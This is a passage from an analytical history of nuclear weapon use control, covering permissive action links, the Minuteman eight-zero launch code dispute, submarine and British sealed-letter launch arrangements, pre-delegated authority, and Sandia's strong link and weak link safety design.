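
### What the commanders feared

The military strongly opposed PALs at first. Bellovin's explanation is that it resented the suggestion that American soldiers were not trustworthy and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. General Lyman Lemnitzer described the concern about reliability in concrete terms at Holifield's closed hearing. He was then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe, where he would depend on the locked weapons himself.

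Lemnitzer accepted that the locks served a purpose where foreigners could reach the weapons, but he objected to rushing them onto weapons held only by Americans. "We can be disarmed in effect," he said, by a device that kept commanders from using their weapons effectively. He said communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and American troops might be unable to use the weapons in front of them because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters or a radio link had failed.

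Sandia Corporation, which favoured coded switches, had warned the year before that remote control might also give an enemy a way to disable a significant part of the American force, by subversion if not by attack.

Wiesner briefly addressed the fear that the lock itself might break. He told Kennedy that the equipment was simple and that people now generally agreed it would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. This was a confident claim for hardware that he also described as "development quality" and proposed to install in a crash programme. Even so, engineers can test a simple switch, and the risk of its failing is modest compared with the risk of headquarters being bombed in a war.

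The serious problem was that a crew might not have the code, and Wiesner called this problem one of "communication and management". His best argument was that a crew needs an order to fire anyway, and wherever headquarters can send the order, it should be able to send the code too. Suppose that in wartime an order reaches 90% of crews, and that a code in the same message is garbled 1% of the time. The lock then prevents 1 in 100 authorised uses. If the code instead travels separately, on a line that independently fails 10% of the time, the lock prevents 1 in 10. Sending the two together is better because they then mostly fail together, and the lock blocks no authorised use if the crew never received an order.

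That argument depends on the order coming from above at the time. Feaver and Geers report that during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, General Lauris Norstad, Lemnitzer's predecessor in Europe, had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. A commander with such authority may lawfully use his weapons after losing all contact with Washington, but he cannot unlock them unless the codes are already at his headquarters or further down the chain of command.

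### Remedies and what they gave back

Under Wiesner's memorandum, any level of command could hold the code, and the President could release it early to the American custodian beside the weapon if circumstances demanded it. Wiesner wrote that this would return the weapons to "the state of readiness and control that exists today". Early release removes the always failure, in which a weapon can't be used when ordered, but it also removes most of the lock's protection, because two custodians who already have the code can do what they could have done before 1962.

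A government would release the codes early in a crisis, just when Wiesner's third objective, control over forces under high tension or in combat, matters most. Similarly, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, the present American safeguards concentrate on preventing use before the President has authorised any, but the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. Release is also hard to reverse, because even if the crisis passes, the custodians still know the codes until someone has changed them in every weapon.

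Sharing codes among weapons reduces the number of messages headquarters must send. If 1,500 weapons each have their own code, headquarters must deliver 1,500 numbers correctly, and each crew must match the right number to the right weapon. If every 50 weapons share a code, headquarters has to deliver only 30. But anyone who learns one of those 30 codes can open 50 weapons, and an official who wants to release a single weapon has to trust the holders of the other 49. If each code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, an average of 1.5 weapons a year are exposed under either arrangement. With shared codes, however, a leak happens only about once in 33 years and exposes 50 weapons instead of one.

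Grouping also concentrates "always" failures, because one garbled message now disables 50 weapons. Category D switches eased this problem by accepting multiple codes, so officials could assign different arming codes to different groups and release some weapons while keeping others locked. This gave a president more control in a war where only a few weapons might be wanted, but it brought back some of the bookkeeping that shared codes had removed.

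Encryption is another way to shorten the message. Bellovin reports that air force bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form, and he suggests that the order to fire could include the key that decrypts them. The long list of codes would then reach the base in peacetime, when communications are reliable, and only a short key would have to get through in war. A thief who stole only the list could not use it. The key would become the weak point, because it decrypts every code on the list and somebody must be able to send it even after an attack on Washington.

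Testing reduces the worry about broken parts. A crew that can send a test command learns in peacetime whether the lock responds, so a fault need not stay hidden as the W47's corroded mechanism did. Testing weakens "never" less than the other remedies do, but Sandia Corporation identified two ways it still does so. Each electrical monitoring circuit that enters a weapon could let in stray signals, a risk that engineers can make "quite small, but not zero". And a weapon that technicians routinely open for tests and maintenance is difficult to protect against tampering, because the protection has to distinguish a technician from an intruder. Sandia thought that the stronger anti-tamper schemes would require the services to change how they tested and maintained weapons. As a compromise, it suggested sealing off only the explosive and nuclear assembly and the firing set, and leaving the rest accessible.

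These remedies persuaded the generals less than an unexpected benefit did. According to Bellovin, they accepted the locks because locks let them deploy short-range nuclear weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Sandia had foreseen this trade-off in 1961, when it observed that more safety might make a higher degree of readiness acceptable. A lock that causes a few always failures at the moment of use can also let a commander put more weapons where he wants them. The missile submarines, and for many years the Minuteman missiles, did not have PALs. Their commanders had less to gain from the locks because the weapons were far from any front line.

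### How long a lock has to hold

Stein and Feaver (1987), in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, present PALs as a technological answer to the broad problem of ensuring that nobody uses a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The dangers they name are accidents, terrorists, allies, and battlefield commanders acting on their own. A coded lock protects best against the last three. Any of them may have the weapon, so the designer must decide how long the lock has to keep them from using it.

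Sandia Corporation described an ideal system as one that would defeat an intruder who had unlimited information, equipment and skill but lacked the code. It judged this ideal probably unattainable. The practical aim was a system that took so much time, skill and equipment to defeat that an intruder would either not try or take long enough to allow "corrective action". Sandia put no figure on the delay, but the corrective action American forces in Europe could take was to retake the base, recover the weapon or destroy it, each of which takes hours or days. The US military's later definition of use control is similarly modest, covering measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

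The threat model for a PAL is therefore an intruder who has the weapon for hours or days while its owner tries to get it back. It doesn't cover a foreign government that keeps a weapon for years in its own laboratory. Such a government could study the weapon's materials and design even if it never learned the code, so Wiesner thought his fourth objective needed a weapon that could destroy itself. Sandia sketched one, with a sensor to detect entry into a protected volume and a device that would then disable the weapon. Any such mechanism can cause always failures of its own, because a sensor that reacts to a hard knock in transit or to a careless technician ruins a good weapon.

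A lock also doesn't protect against the people who are authorized to hold the code. It means a government no longer has to trust every custodian, pilot and allied colonel, but it must still trust a smaller number of code holders and the channel between them and the weapon. The Soviet Union preferred to rely on people. Bellovin reports that it declined PAL technology when the United States offered it in 1971, and kept a system in which the military, the KGB and a political officer watched one another.

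## Minuteman and the missile submarines: when reliable launch came first

Minuteman, the Air Force's main intercontinental missile, stood in silos on the American plains, and the missile submarines patrolled the deep ocean, so neither an allied colonel nor an advancing army could seize these weapons. Their commanders worried more that a genuine launch order would arrive too late or not at all. For years, Minuteman crews had the code to the missile's lock in the room with them. American missile submarines could launch without a code held ashore until the 1990s, and British submarines still can.

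### Minutes to launch

Minuteman went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and the force grew to 1,000 missiles over the decade. The silos could not move, so a Soviet attack might destroy any missile not yet launched. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces in the last years of the Cold War, recalled that under official policy, the United States was expected to be able to absorb a first wave of attacks. In a passage quoted by Blair (2014), he said that planners never accepted this in practice and built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead landed. A lock that needed a code from outside would delay a launch on that timetable, and it might not open at all.

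Such readiness also made "never" failures more likely. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2019). The Air Force knew of the risk before it deployed the missile. In 1961, a study group on Minuteman's flexibility and safety considered protection against unauthorised launch, among other subjects (declassified *Fletcher Committee Report*, 2016).

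The main protection was the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. According to the National Park Service, which preserves a Minuteman control centre, a coded message came over a speaker, and the two officers on duty checked that it was authentic, then opened a small red safe that held two launch keys. The two locks were too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once, according to Nuclear Companion, a reference site. Before turning the keys, the crew also had to "enable" the missile by sending it a command that prepared it to recognise a launch order. The dispute over Minuteman's codes is about this step.

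### Eight zeros

Bruce Blair, later a nuclear security researcher at Princeton, was a Minuteman launch officer between 1972 and 1974. He helped control ten missiles and had backup responsibility for 40 more, according to a National Park Service biography. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), he wrote that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, had set the missiles' locks to eight zeros. In his account, SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with a real order. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, believed the locks were working until Blair told him otherwise.

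A decade later, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether the claim was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that crews had never enabled a Minuteman with a code of eight zeros. Blair (2015) answered with three documents.

One is a technical manual in effect in June 1973. It shows a panel with eight thumbwheels for a code, set "under normal conditions" to 00000000. In the launch checklist, a crew member turns a switch to ENABLE, but there is no step for entering a code. In a second manual, dated March 1978, the crew must dial in an unlock code before turning the switch. The third document, SAC's own history of 1977, describes a programme called Rivet Save, for which SAC had to end each control centre's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from it. From then on, the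 code would arrive in the message that authorised a launch.

SAC's history is the best evidence because SAC wrote it for internal use in 1978, long before anyone was arguing about whether the launch codes were all zeros. It shows that the enable code was inside the control centre until Rivet Save. The Air Force told Congress that crews in the 1970s had to receive a code before launching, but this evidence suggests that was true only from about 1977.

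The digits are less certain. Zeros "under normal conditions" could have been a resting position, with another code for war, although the checklist would then need a step for entering that code. According to the 1973 manual, the switch made a "secure code" available to a second panel, so perhaps the equipment sent a stored code to the missile and the zeros were only the setting that released it. In that case the Air Force's denial could be literally correct, and so could Blair's account of what crews did. The two manuals cover different models, Minuteman II and Minuteman III, so comparing them cannot by itself prove that the procedure changed on either one. Blair's memory covers only two of the fifteen years in question. These doubts don't affect the main finding that a crew before 1977 needed nothing from outside to enable its missiles.

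Popular retellings often add that SAC disobeyed President Kennedy. Commonplace Facts (2020), a blog, attributes the all-zero codes to his 1962 order for locks, but that order covered weapons assigned to NATO commands. According to Nextgov, Blair accused the Air Force of violating the order's spirit.

### A lock that exists and a lock in use

For fifteen years, then, Minuteman had a coded lock, but the chance *u* that a disloyal crew could enable a missile was about the same as it would have been without one. The extra switch may still have prevented some mistakes, since nobody could launch with the keys alone. An inspector would have found a panel with eight code wheels, and would have had to read the checklist or watch a drill to learn that the lock did not restrain the crew. A lock of this kind can be worse than none if officials rely on it when they decide how many missiles to keep on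 alert.

SAC started to use the lock in earnest because it wanted to save money. Nuclear Companion reports that Rivet Save cut the number of crew members by a third and shortened the alert shift from 36 hours to 24, with one of the two officers allowed to sleep. That weakened the two-person rule, so SAC removed the code from the control centre to compensate. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, which broke the rule, and that the Air Force ignored it. If so, crews had often broken the two-person rule during the years when the lock was also unused.

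A working lock also has to be maintained. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes for enabling and launching Minuteman III. The Air Force has to change those codes in every missile each year, and a commander writing for Air Force Global Strike Command called this the most challenging peacetime operation. It took weeks of planning and hundreds of specialists, and the missiles had to stay on alert throughout. MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* (2024) reports that the Air Force first changed the codes remotely across the whole force in 2024.

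People also lose codes. General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Clinton, wrote that the president's authorisation codes were once missing for months and that the United States could not have retaliated without them. These codes identify the president and do not unlock missiles, but by Shelton's account, losing them would have caused an always failure for the whole arsenal. Arms Control Wonk (2010), an arms control blog, notes that a former military aide had told a similar story and gives reasons to doubt the aide's version.

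### Why the submarines had no codes from shore

Missile submarines are meant to survive a first strike and retaliate, possibly after the attack has destroyed Washington and many radio stations. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) described their links with the president as few, fragile and one-way. A submarine on patrol listens but avoids transmitting, because a transmission could reveal its position. If a code arrives garbled, the crew cannot ask for it again and has to wait for a repeat broadcast.

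Others in the submarine community thought the links were much better. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, an agency outside the Navy evaluated every patrol and found that contact with submarines on alert had been "virtually unbroken" for two decades. Both descriptions could be accurate, since no enemy had attacked the transmitters during those patrols.

The unlock code can be sent in the same message as the launch order, as Kennedy's science adviser had proposed for the weapons in Europe, so poor communications are a weaker argument against locks than they first appear. A lock is a much bigger problem if the submarine is supposed to fire even when no order can reach it, because the code couldn't reach it either.

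The Navy also resisted locks because it trusted its officers. In the late 1980s Jerry Miller, who had taken part in a 1961 war game on the survival of the Polaris submarines, wrote to The Submarine Review about a campaign to put PALs on their successor, Trident. He complained that the campaigners imagined a captain blowing up the world alone or with the crew's help, and did not understand the term "special trust and confidence". He feared that locks would make the missiles less reliable and so weaken deterrence. He also acknowledged that the Navy had a financial interest, since a more successful system could expect a larger share of the defence budget. He did not estimate how much less reliable the locks would make the missiles, but suggested that younger officers build a model to find out.

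The Navy used a procedure that involved much of the crew instead of a code from shore. A launch took several keys and announcements over the public address system. The captain gives the order but does not hold the trigger. *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war* (Sagalyn, 2015) describes a drill aboard the USS *Pennsylvania* in which the weapons officer held it. A captain therefore could not launch alone, but a willing crew could launch without a code from shore.

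### The Kirkpatrick committee

The change began with a committee that Defence Secretary Dick Cheney set up under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Its mandate covered both sides of the always-never dilemma, and Cheney also asked it whether coded control devices on sea-based weapons were desirable and feasible. The committee reported in 1992. Its recommendations are still largely classified, but NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds "compelling evidence" that the Pentagon acted on a recommendation to add the devices to missile submarines. Official documents of 1994 and 1995 mention the plan, and secondary sources put its completion in 1996 or 1997.

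The committee's reasoning is not public, but it is known to have judged that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. Such an attack was the Navy's best reason for fearing an always failure, and the end of the Cold War made it much less likely. Engineers had known how to build coded locks for thirty years, so the strategic situation probably mattered more than any advance in technology.

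The committee also considered devices that would destroy a missile after launch. In theory these could undo an accidental or unauthorized launch, but an enemy who learned the destruct signal could use it to stop a real retaliation. NTI found little public information on what the committee recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it. Since 2020 NTI and three networks of former officials and experts have urged other nuclear-armed states to hold similar "fail-safe" reviews, according to Berghofer (2025).

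### Britain's sealed letters

Britain has kept the arrangement that the United States gave up. When a peer asked in 1995 whether the new Trident submarines would have coded devices, the minister replied only that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent" (Hansard, 1995). Officials disclosed some of the procedures to a BBC radio programme in 2008. The fullest account is *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), by a retired rear admiral who once oversaw the command system.

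Soon after taking office, each British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government and its means of sending orders. A commander may open the letter only after a long series of checks to establish that this has happened. Until then, only the prime minister knows what it says, so an enemy cannot count on escaping retaliation by destroying London.

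Gower explains that the submarines have no PALs because of this policy. A submarine that may have to fire after everyone ashore is dead must carry everything it needs for a launch. The sealed letter could include a code, but the lock would then be only as secure as the safe that held the letter. A faulty lock would also do more damage to Britain's deterrent than to that of the United States, which has several submarines at sea, as well as bombers and silos. Britain keeps one submarine on patrol at a time, so a 1% chance of a lock failing would be a 1% chance of losing the whole retaliatory force.

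While the government survives, control of the missiles relies mostly on procedure. Two people handle the prime minister's message at every stage, and on board, two officers other than the commander authenticate it. The missiles have no targets set and are normally at several days' notice to fire, which slows an unauthorised launch but does not block it. Gower reports that in more than fifty years the system has never failed to deliver a test firing message. That record supports "always" in peacetime, but it is little evidence of how well the system would work after a nuclear attack, the situation for which the letters exist.

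The United States once offered Britain its lock technology. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, writes that Britain declined and relied instead on military professionalism. Pakistan refused a similar offer because it suspected that the Americans would hide something in the locks that could disable its weapons.

### Authority given in advance

The sealed letter is a narrow form of pre-delegation, and American presidents used a broader one. Feaver and Geers identify three features of nuclear war that pushed the presidents towards it: an attack could come very fast, it could come as a surprise, and only specially trained people could operate the weapons.

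The alternatives to pre-delegation had serious drawbacks. If an attack killed the president, the constitutional line of succession might move too slowly and pass power to someone who knew nothing of the war plans. Letting command pass automatically to the next military officer was legally doubtful, and it could leave several people acting as president if communications failed and then recovered. Pre-delegation kept legal authority with the president and could be as narrow as the president wished. Feaver and Geers find the case for it strongest for air defence missiles, which had only a short time to work and would have exploded mostly over American and Canadian territory.

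In practice the instructions went further. By 1968 a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of them, and answering a conventional attack only with non-nuclear weapons. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of its pre-delegated authority. It is not publicly known whether any remains, though a speaker at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (2017) said that no general, admiral or defence secretary has the authority to order nuclear use.

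Narang (2020) argues that every nuclear state gives its forces the ability to use the weapons at some point, so states differ mainly in when they give it. Arceneaux sorts states by that timing. Under delegative control, the forces have usable weapons in peacetime. Under conditional control, they get usable weapons early in a crisis, and under assertive control, only late in one. A British submarine on patrol fits delegative control, since its crew always has the ability to fire but not the authority.

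Arceneaux worries that an enemy who sees warheads being moved to missiles during a crisis may expect an attack and strike first. Early release also gives officers more influence over nuclear decisions just as politicians are trying to calm the crisis, and it happens when everyone is most likely to misread events. His main example is Russia, which would probably move warheads out of central storage and remove its locks early in a conflict. War could then become more likely as Ukraine or NATO approached a Russian red line, even if neither crossed it. Late release avoids much of this danger but raises the risk that a first strike will leave the state unable to respond.

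The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about possible crises, since no state has yet used nuclear weapons in this way. It also applies better to missiles on land than to those on submarines. Gower points out that a prime minister can secretly raise a patrolling submarine's readiness, so an enemy would see nothing to react to. The submarine avoids the dangerous handover because its crew already has the weapons, but this means "never" always depends on the crew.

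### One rogue officer or a whole crew

Under the two-person rule, a launch requires both officers to act. If one officer in 1,000 would launch without orders, and officers decided independently, a pair would do so one time in a million. But if a rogue officer could persuade or force a loyal partner one time in a hundred, the risk would rise to about one in 48,000. That is roughly twenty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from one officer influencing the other. Proposals for AI chips that need signatures from several parties also depend on those parties deciding independently.

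Crews do influence each other. In 2014 Air Force investigators found that 34 missile officers had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests, and 92 eventually lost their certification, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. Cheating on a test is very different from launching a missile, but it shows that officers who work together can come to accept breaking a rule, as Blair's sleeping crews apparently had.

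As an additional safeguard, a normal Minuteman launch takes commands from two separate control centres, so a disloyal pair would need another pair to join it. On a submarine, everyone whose help the captain needs is in the same hull, hears news from the same few sources and is trained to obey the same person. Adding more people to the procedure makes a conspiracy harder, but it gives much less protection if the whole crew wrongly believes that war has begun, because they might all turn their keys in good faith. UK Defence Journal writes that a British commander with the crew's support could launch without any code, and that Britain relies purely on military discipline to prevent it.

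A code held ashore guards against this kind of shared mistake, because the person who releases it is outside the submarine and may have better information. It doesn't guard against the same mistake by the president, who has sole authority to order a launch under American doctrine. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, examines proposals to require a second person's consent to the president's order. He takes seriously the objection that an enemy could then block retaliation by killing either of the two.

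## Strong links and weak links: a design that eased the trade-off

The W47's safing wire and the coded locks in Europe both made a weapon less likely to work for authorized users. Engineers at Sandia later found a way to make accidental detonation far less likely while reducing reliability only slightly. Their design blocks electrical energy until it receives a particular signal, which a crew can easily send but a crash or fire is very unlikely to produce. They developed it after a series of bomber accidents, the best known of which happened in North Carolina.

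### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert, flying with nuclear weapons ready for use, broke up near Goldsboro after its right wing failed. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) reports that less than three years earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of accidental detonation in sealed bombs like these a "negligible factor", partly because four separate controls had to operate first.

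In one of the bombs, almost every control operated. Wellerstein (2013) gives the sequence in *The final switch*, drawing on a declassified Sandia review. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that the crew would normally have removed from the cockpit before an attack. The bomb's generator supplied power as the bomb left the aircraft. Pressure switches responded to the fall, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal. There was no nuclear explosion because one more switch, controlled from the cockpit, was still in the safe position.

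The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The National Security Archive adds that the impact turned this bomb's safety switch to "armed" but also damaged contacts needed for a detonation. According to the review that Wellerstein quotes, the bomb's high explosive went off, but Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, write that the bomb broke apart without exploding.

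In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety work at Sandia, assessed a popular account of the crash. He corrected some of its errors but agreed that the first bomb had come close to a nuclear explosion. He wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented one. The last switch did its job, and an engineer in an internal Sandia film points out that some people could therefore say the bomb had worked exactly as designed. But the same film mentions some 30 incidents in which a switch of this kind had operated inadvertently. Such a switch needed only a 28-volt signal, which was the ordinary supply voltage on an aircraft.

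The bomb had several safeguards, but they were not independent. Plummer and Greenwood observe that accidents often mimic the way a weapon is delivered. The pressure switches at Goldsboro worked as designed, because the bomb had left an aircraft and was falling. Suppose a bomb has five safeguards and each fails in one crash in a hundred. If they fail independently, all five fail in one crash in ten billion. But if a fall from the aircraft always defeats four of them, the bomb's safety in that fall depends on the fifth, which fails one time in a hundred.

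### The limits set in 1968

Later accidents exposed weapons to conditions that their designers had not expected. In December 1964 a bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and burned, so its bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat. Crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968 spread radioactive material widely. On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which passed the military's requirements to the weapon builders, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission with numerical limits on premature nuclear detonation. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces the wording. The probability must not exceed:

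- 1 in 10⁹ per weapon lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- 1 in 10⁶ per exposure or accident, in abnormal environments.

The commonly reported figures are therefore right, but they come with conditions. Both limits apply only before the weapon receives its prearm signal, which Walske's letter equated with launch. They cover malfunctions of the weapon's own components when it is receiving no signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. They also apply only in the environments that the weapon's planning documents describe. Neither limit covers a detonation by someone who sends the correct signals without permission.

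Walske's letter defined a normal environment as one in which the weapon should keep its full reliability, and an abnormal environment as one in which it isn't expected to. This definition did much to ease the dilemma, because designers no longer had to keep the weapon working through a crash or a fire and could let the accident itself disable it.

The National Security Archive instead describes the standard as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. The two versions are compatible. If 10,000 weapons each last ten years, a lifetime risk of one in a billion per weapon adds up to one in a million per year for the whole arsenal. The accident limit gives the same figure if one weapon a year is in an accident. American weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, about one a year, though several of these involved more than one weapon.

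None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but 32 accidents are too few to show that weapons met the limit. If the risk had been 9% per accident, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of them caused a nuclear explosion. The evidence is weaker still because some of the early bombs did not have their nuclear material inside. *A Perfect Record*, a study of risk assessment for American nuclear weapons, also notes the shortage of data and warns that official assessments may not adequately consider human error. In 2007, for example, the Air Force shipped six nuclear-armed cruise missiles to another base by mistake, and they sat unguarded for hours.

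### A barrier with a guarded opening

Before 1968, analysts tried to calculate how a damaged weapon would behave. They assumed, for instance, that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuits, or that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Engineers were relying on the accident to create a safety device out of "charred insulation or melted solder". Plummer and Greenwood write that some of these assumptions had no technical basis and were grossly misleading. A short circuit might cause further damage with unpredictable effects.

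Sandia's alternative, enhanced nuclear detonation safety, was to make one small region of the weapon respond predictably, whatever happened to the rest. This exclusion region contains the parts critical for a nuclear detonation. A barrier around it keeps out energy from lightning, a power line or damaged aircraft wiring. A perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but also unusable, because some energy has to get in to fire the detonators. The barrier therefore has an opening, which a strong link blocks.

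A strong link is a rugged mechanical switch that blocks the firing energy until it receives a long, patterned signal. A motor or solenoid moves the switch, and either will respond to ordinary current. The designers therefore put a mechanism that works like a combination lock between the motor or solenoid and the switch. Only the right sequence of movements opens the path for the firing energy.

Weapons typically have two strong links in series, each with its own pattern. Wolfgang explains that engineers can then aim for a failure probability of one in a thousand for each, instead of one in a million for a single device. This target is much easier to test, because about 3,000 trials without a failure would support it with 95% confidence, a thousandth of the number needed for one in a million. Designers use different types of mechanism for the two strong links so that a single cause is less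 likely to open both.

The first generation paired an "intent" strong link with a "trajectory" strong link. A person's deliberate action opens an intent link, and the conditions of a real delivery open a trajectory link. In an accident like Goldsboro, a falling bomb might reproduce some of those conditions, so protection would depend mostly on the intent link.

No barrier survives every fire. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails permanently at a fairly low temperature. A common choice is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. Its materials melt in a jet-fuel fire before the strong links or the barrier give way, and after that it no longer matters whether the strong links hold. Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel padlock and the weak link to an ice cream bar.

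| Situation | Strong links | Weak link | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Block energy | Intact | No detonation |
| Authorised use | Open after the correct signals | Intact | Weapon can detonate |
| Contact with a power line | Block energy | Intact | Protection depends on the strong links |
| Long fuel fire | May fail | Already destroyed | Weapon is permanently disabled |

The weak link deliberately causes an always failure, but only in a weapon that has been through conditions in which nobody requires it to work. The link must survive normal service, so its material must fail well above the harshest normal conditions but well below those that damage a strong link. In wartime, however, the weak link could also disable weapons that commanders still wanted to use if an enemy attack started a fire.

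### Why accidents rarely produce the signal

The signal that opens a strong link is called a unique signal. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992), it is meant to unambiguously communicate an intention to detonate, in a form that accidents are highly unlikely to duplicate. It often consists of 24 events, each of type A or type B. If a damaged circuit produced As and Bs at random, like coin tosses, it would match a given pattern about once in 17 million (2²⁴) attempts.

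However, a damaged circuit can produce events in a pattern rather than at random. A circuit that is stuck on might produce a string of As, and a loose contact might alternate between A and B. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* warns that a simple probability is deceptive for this reason. The chance of an accidental match depends on the other traffic on the line and on how much each event depends on the ones before it.

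Suppose a faulty circuit starts with A or B at random and then repeats its last event 90% of the time. It produces 24 As in a row in about 4% of attempts, so a string of As would be a bad signal. But it produces a particular pattern with 12 changes and 11 repeats less than once in a trillion attempts. If the circuit instead changes 90% of the time, it alternates perfectly in about 9% of attempts and matches the mixed pattern less than once in 500 billion. A mixed pattern therefore protects well against both faults, even though all patterns would be equally likely if the circuit behaved randomly.

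Most strong links also allow only one try. After a wrong event the mechanism locks, and further input can neither advance nor reset it. A fire that sends electrical noise through the wiring for an hour therefore has one chance to produce the right pattern instead of thousands. The protection would be weaker if a single short command could release the whole pattern from a computer's memory, because an accident could then release it by producing that command alone. Sandia's paper on dependence suggests communicating each event at the highest level of the communication system, to keep one fault from producing several events.

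An authorised crew has equipment that sends the correct pattern, so a longer pattern adds little risk that its signal will fail. If each event has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being garbled, a 24-event signal fails about once in 4,200 attempts and a 48-event signal about once in 2,100. Doubling the length also cuts the chance of a random match from 1 in 17 million to 1 in 280 trillion. The real improvement would be smaller, because faults are not random, but it would still far outweigh the extra failures.

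The input that armed the bomb through the old 28-volt switch was also common in a damaged aircraft, so engineers could only protect the switch against stray current by making it harder to operate on purpose. With a unique signal, authorised and accidental inputs look very different, so a strong link can accept nearly all authorised inputs and reject nearly all accidental ones. The pattern doesn't have to be secret for this purpose, since publishing it would not make a fire more likely to produce it.

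### What the improvement cost

Each strong link is another part that must work. If each opens correctly 99.9% of the time, two of them reduce the weapon's reliability by about 0.2 percentage points. Strong links are also mechanical and, like the W47's safing device, may have to move after decades in storage. A built-in monitor reports a strong link's status, which helps reveal some faults. Plummer and Greenwood report that the second generation of strong links, developed in the early 1980s, had simpler mechanisms with fewer parts, partly to cut costs and improve reliability.

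The first generation also had safety weaknesses. Its weak link, a capacitor, was not always close to the strong links, so a local hot spot could damage a strong link while the capacitor still worked. The detonator cables also ran outside the protected firing equipment, where an accident might feed energy directly into them. Livermore's solution was a strong link at the detonator. It keeps a small explosive pellet out of line, so the detonator cannot set off the main explosive until the correct signal moves the pellet into place.

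Ideally each strong link would have its own weak link, but designers did not always have room for both pairs, and many older weapons had no room for strong links at all. One alternative was to return to separable weapons, which keep the plutonium away from the explosive until arming. Kidder notes that this design could prevent both a nuclear yield and the spread of plutonium in an accident. But such weapons would be larger, heavier, more complex and probably less dependable, which would bring back much of the original trade-off.

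The biggest problem was delay. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, signed a letter urging the government to retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon. According to the National Security Archive, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly responded by delaying. When Sandia's staff displayed weapon parts they had burned and crushed, some defence officials reacted angrily because they saw the display as a challenge to their management.

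A formal review then found that nobody could calculate how unsafe the older weapons were in an accident. Senior officials decided to do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually because no accidental detonation had occurred. This was a poor argument, since there had been too few accidents to rule out even a fairly high risk. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but the four weapons with the most urgent problems were still a concern in the mid-1980s.

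The first weapon with the new electrical protection, a version of the B61 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977. In Kidder's 1991 list of 31 warhead types and versions, 14 had the full protection. Twelve had none of the modern safety features, though the military had retired or was retiring ten of these. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, considered the electrical problem solved because the remaining unprotected weapons were leaving the stockpile. Three years later, Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons still lacked the new kind of strong link. By 2012, according to Wolfgang, every modern system in the stockpile followed the design.

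### The Drell panel

In 1990 the heads of the weapons laboratories told Congress about safety concerns, which the *Washington Post* reported. The House Armed Services Committee appointed a panel of three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University. According to Mello, who was writing for a group opposed to new warhead work, the panel reported that December that some weapons were less safe from accidental detonation than officials had believed, and that most lacked the latest protection against spreading plutonium in a fire or explosion.

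The panel recommended three features for every bomb and cruise missile loaded onto aircraft. The first was the exclusion region with its strong and weak links. The second was insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to detonate in a fire or on impact. The third was a fire-resistant pit, a metal shell that keeps molten plutonium from escaping. The other two were needed because strong links block only electrical energy and can't stop a hard impact from setting off the explosive.

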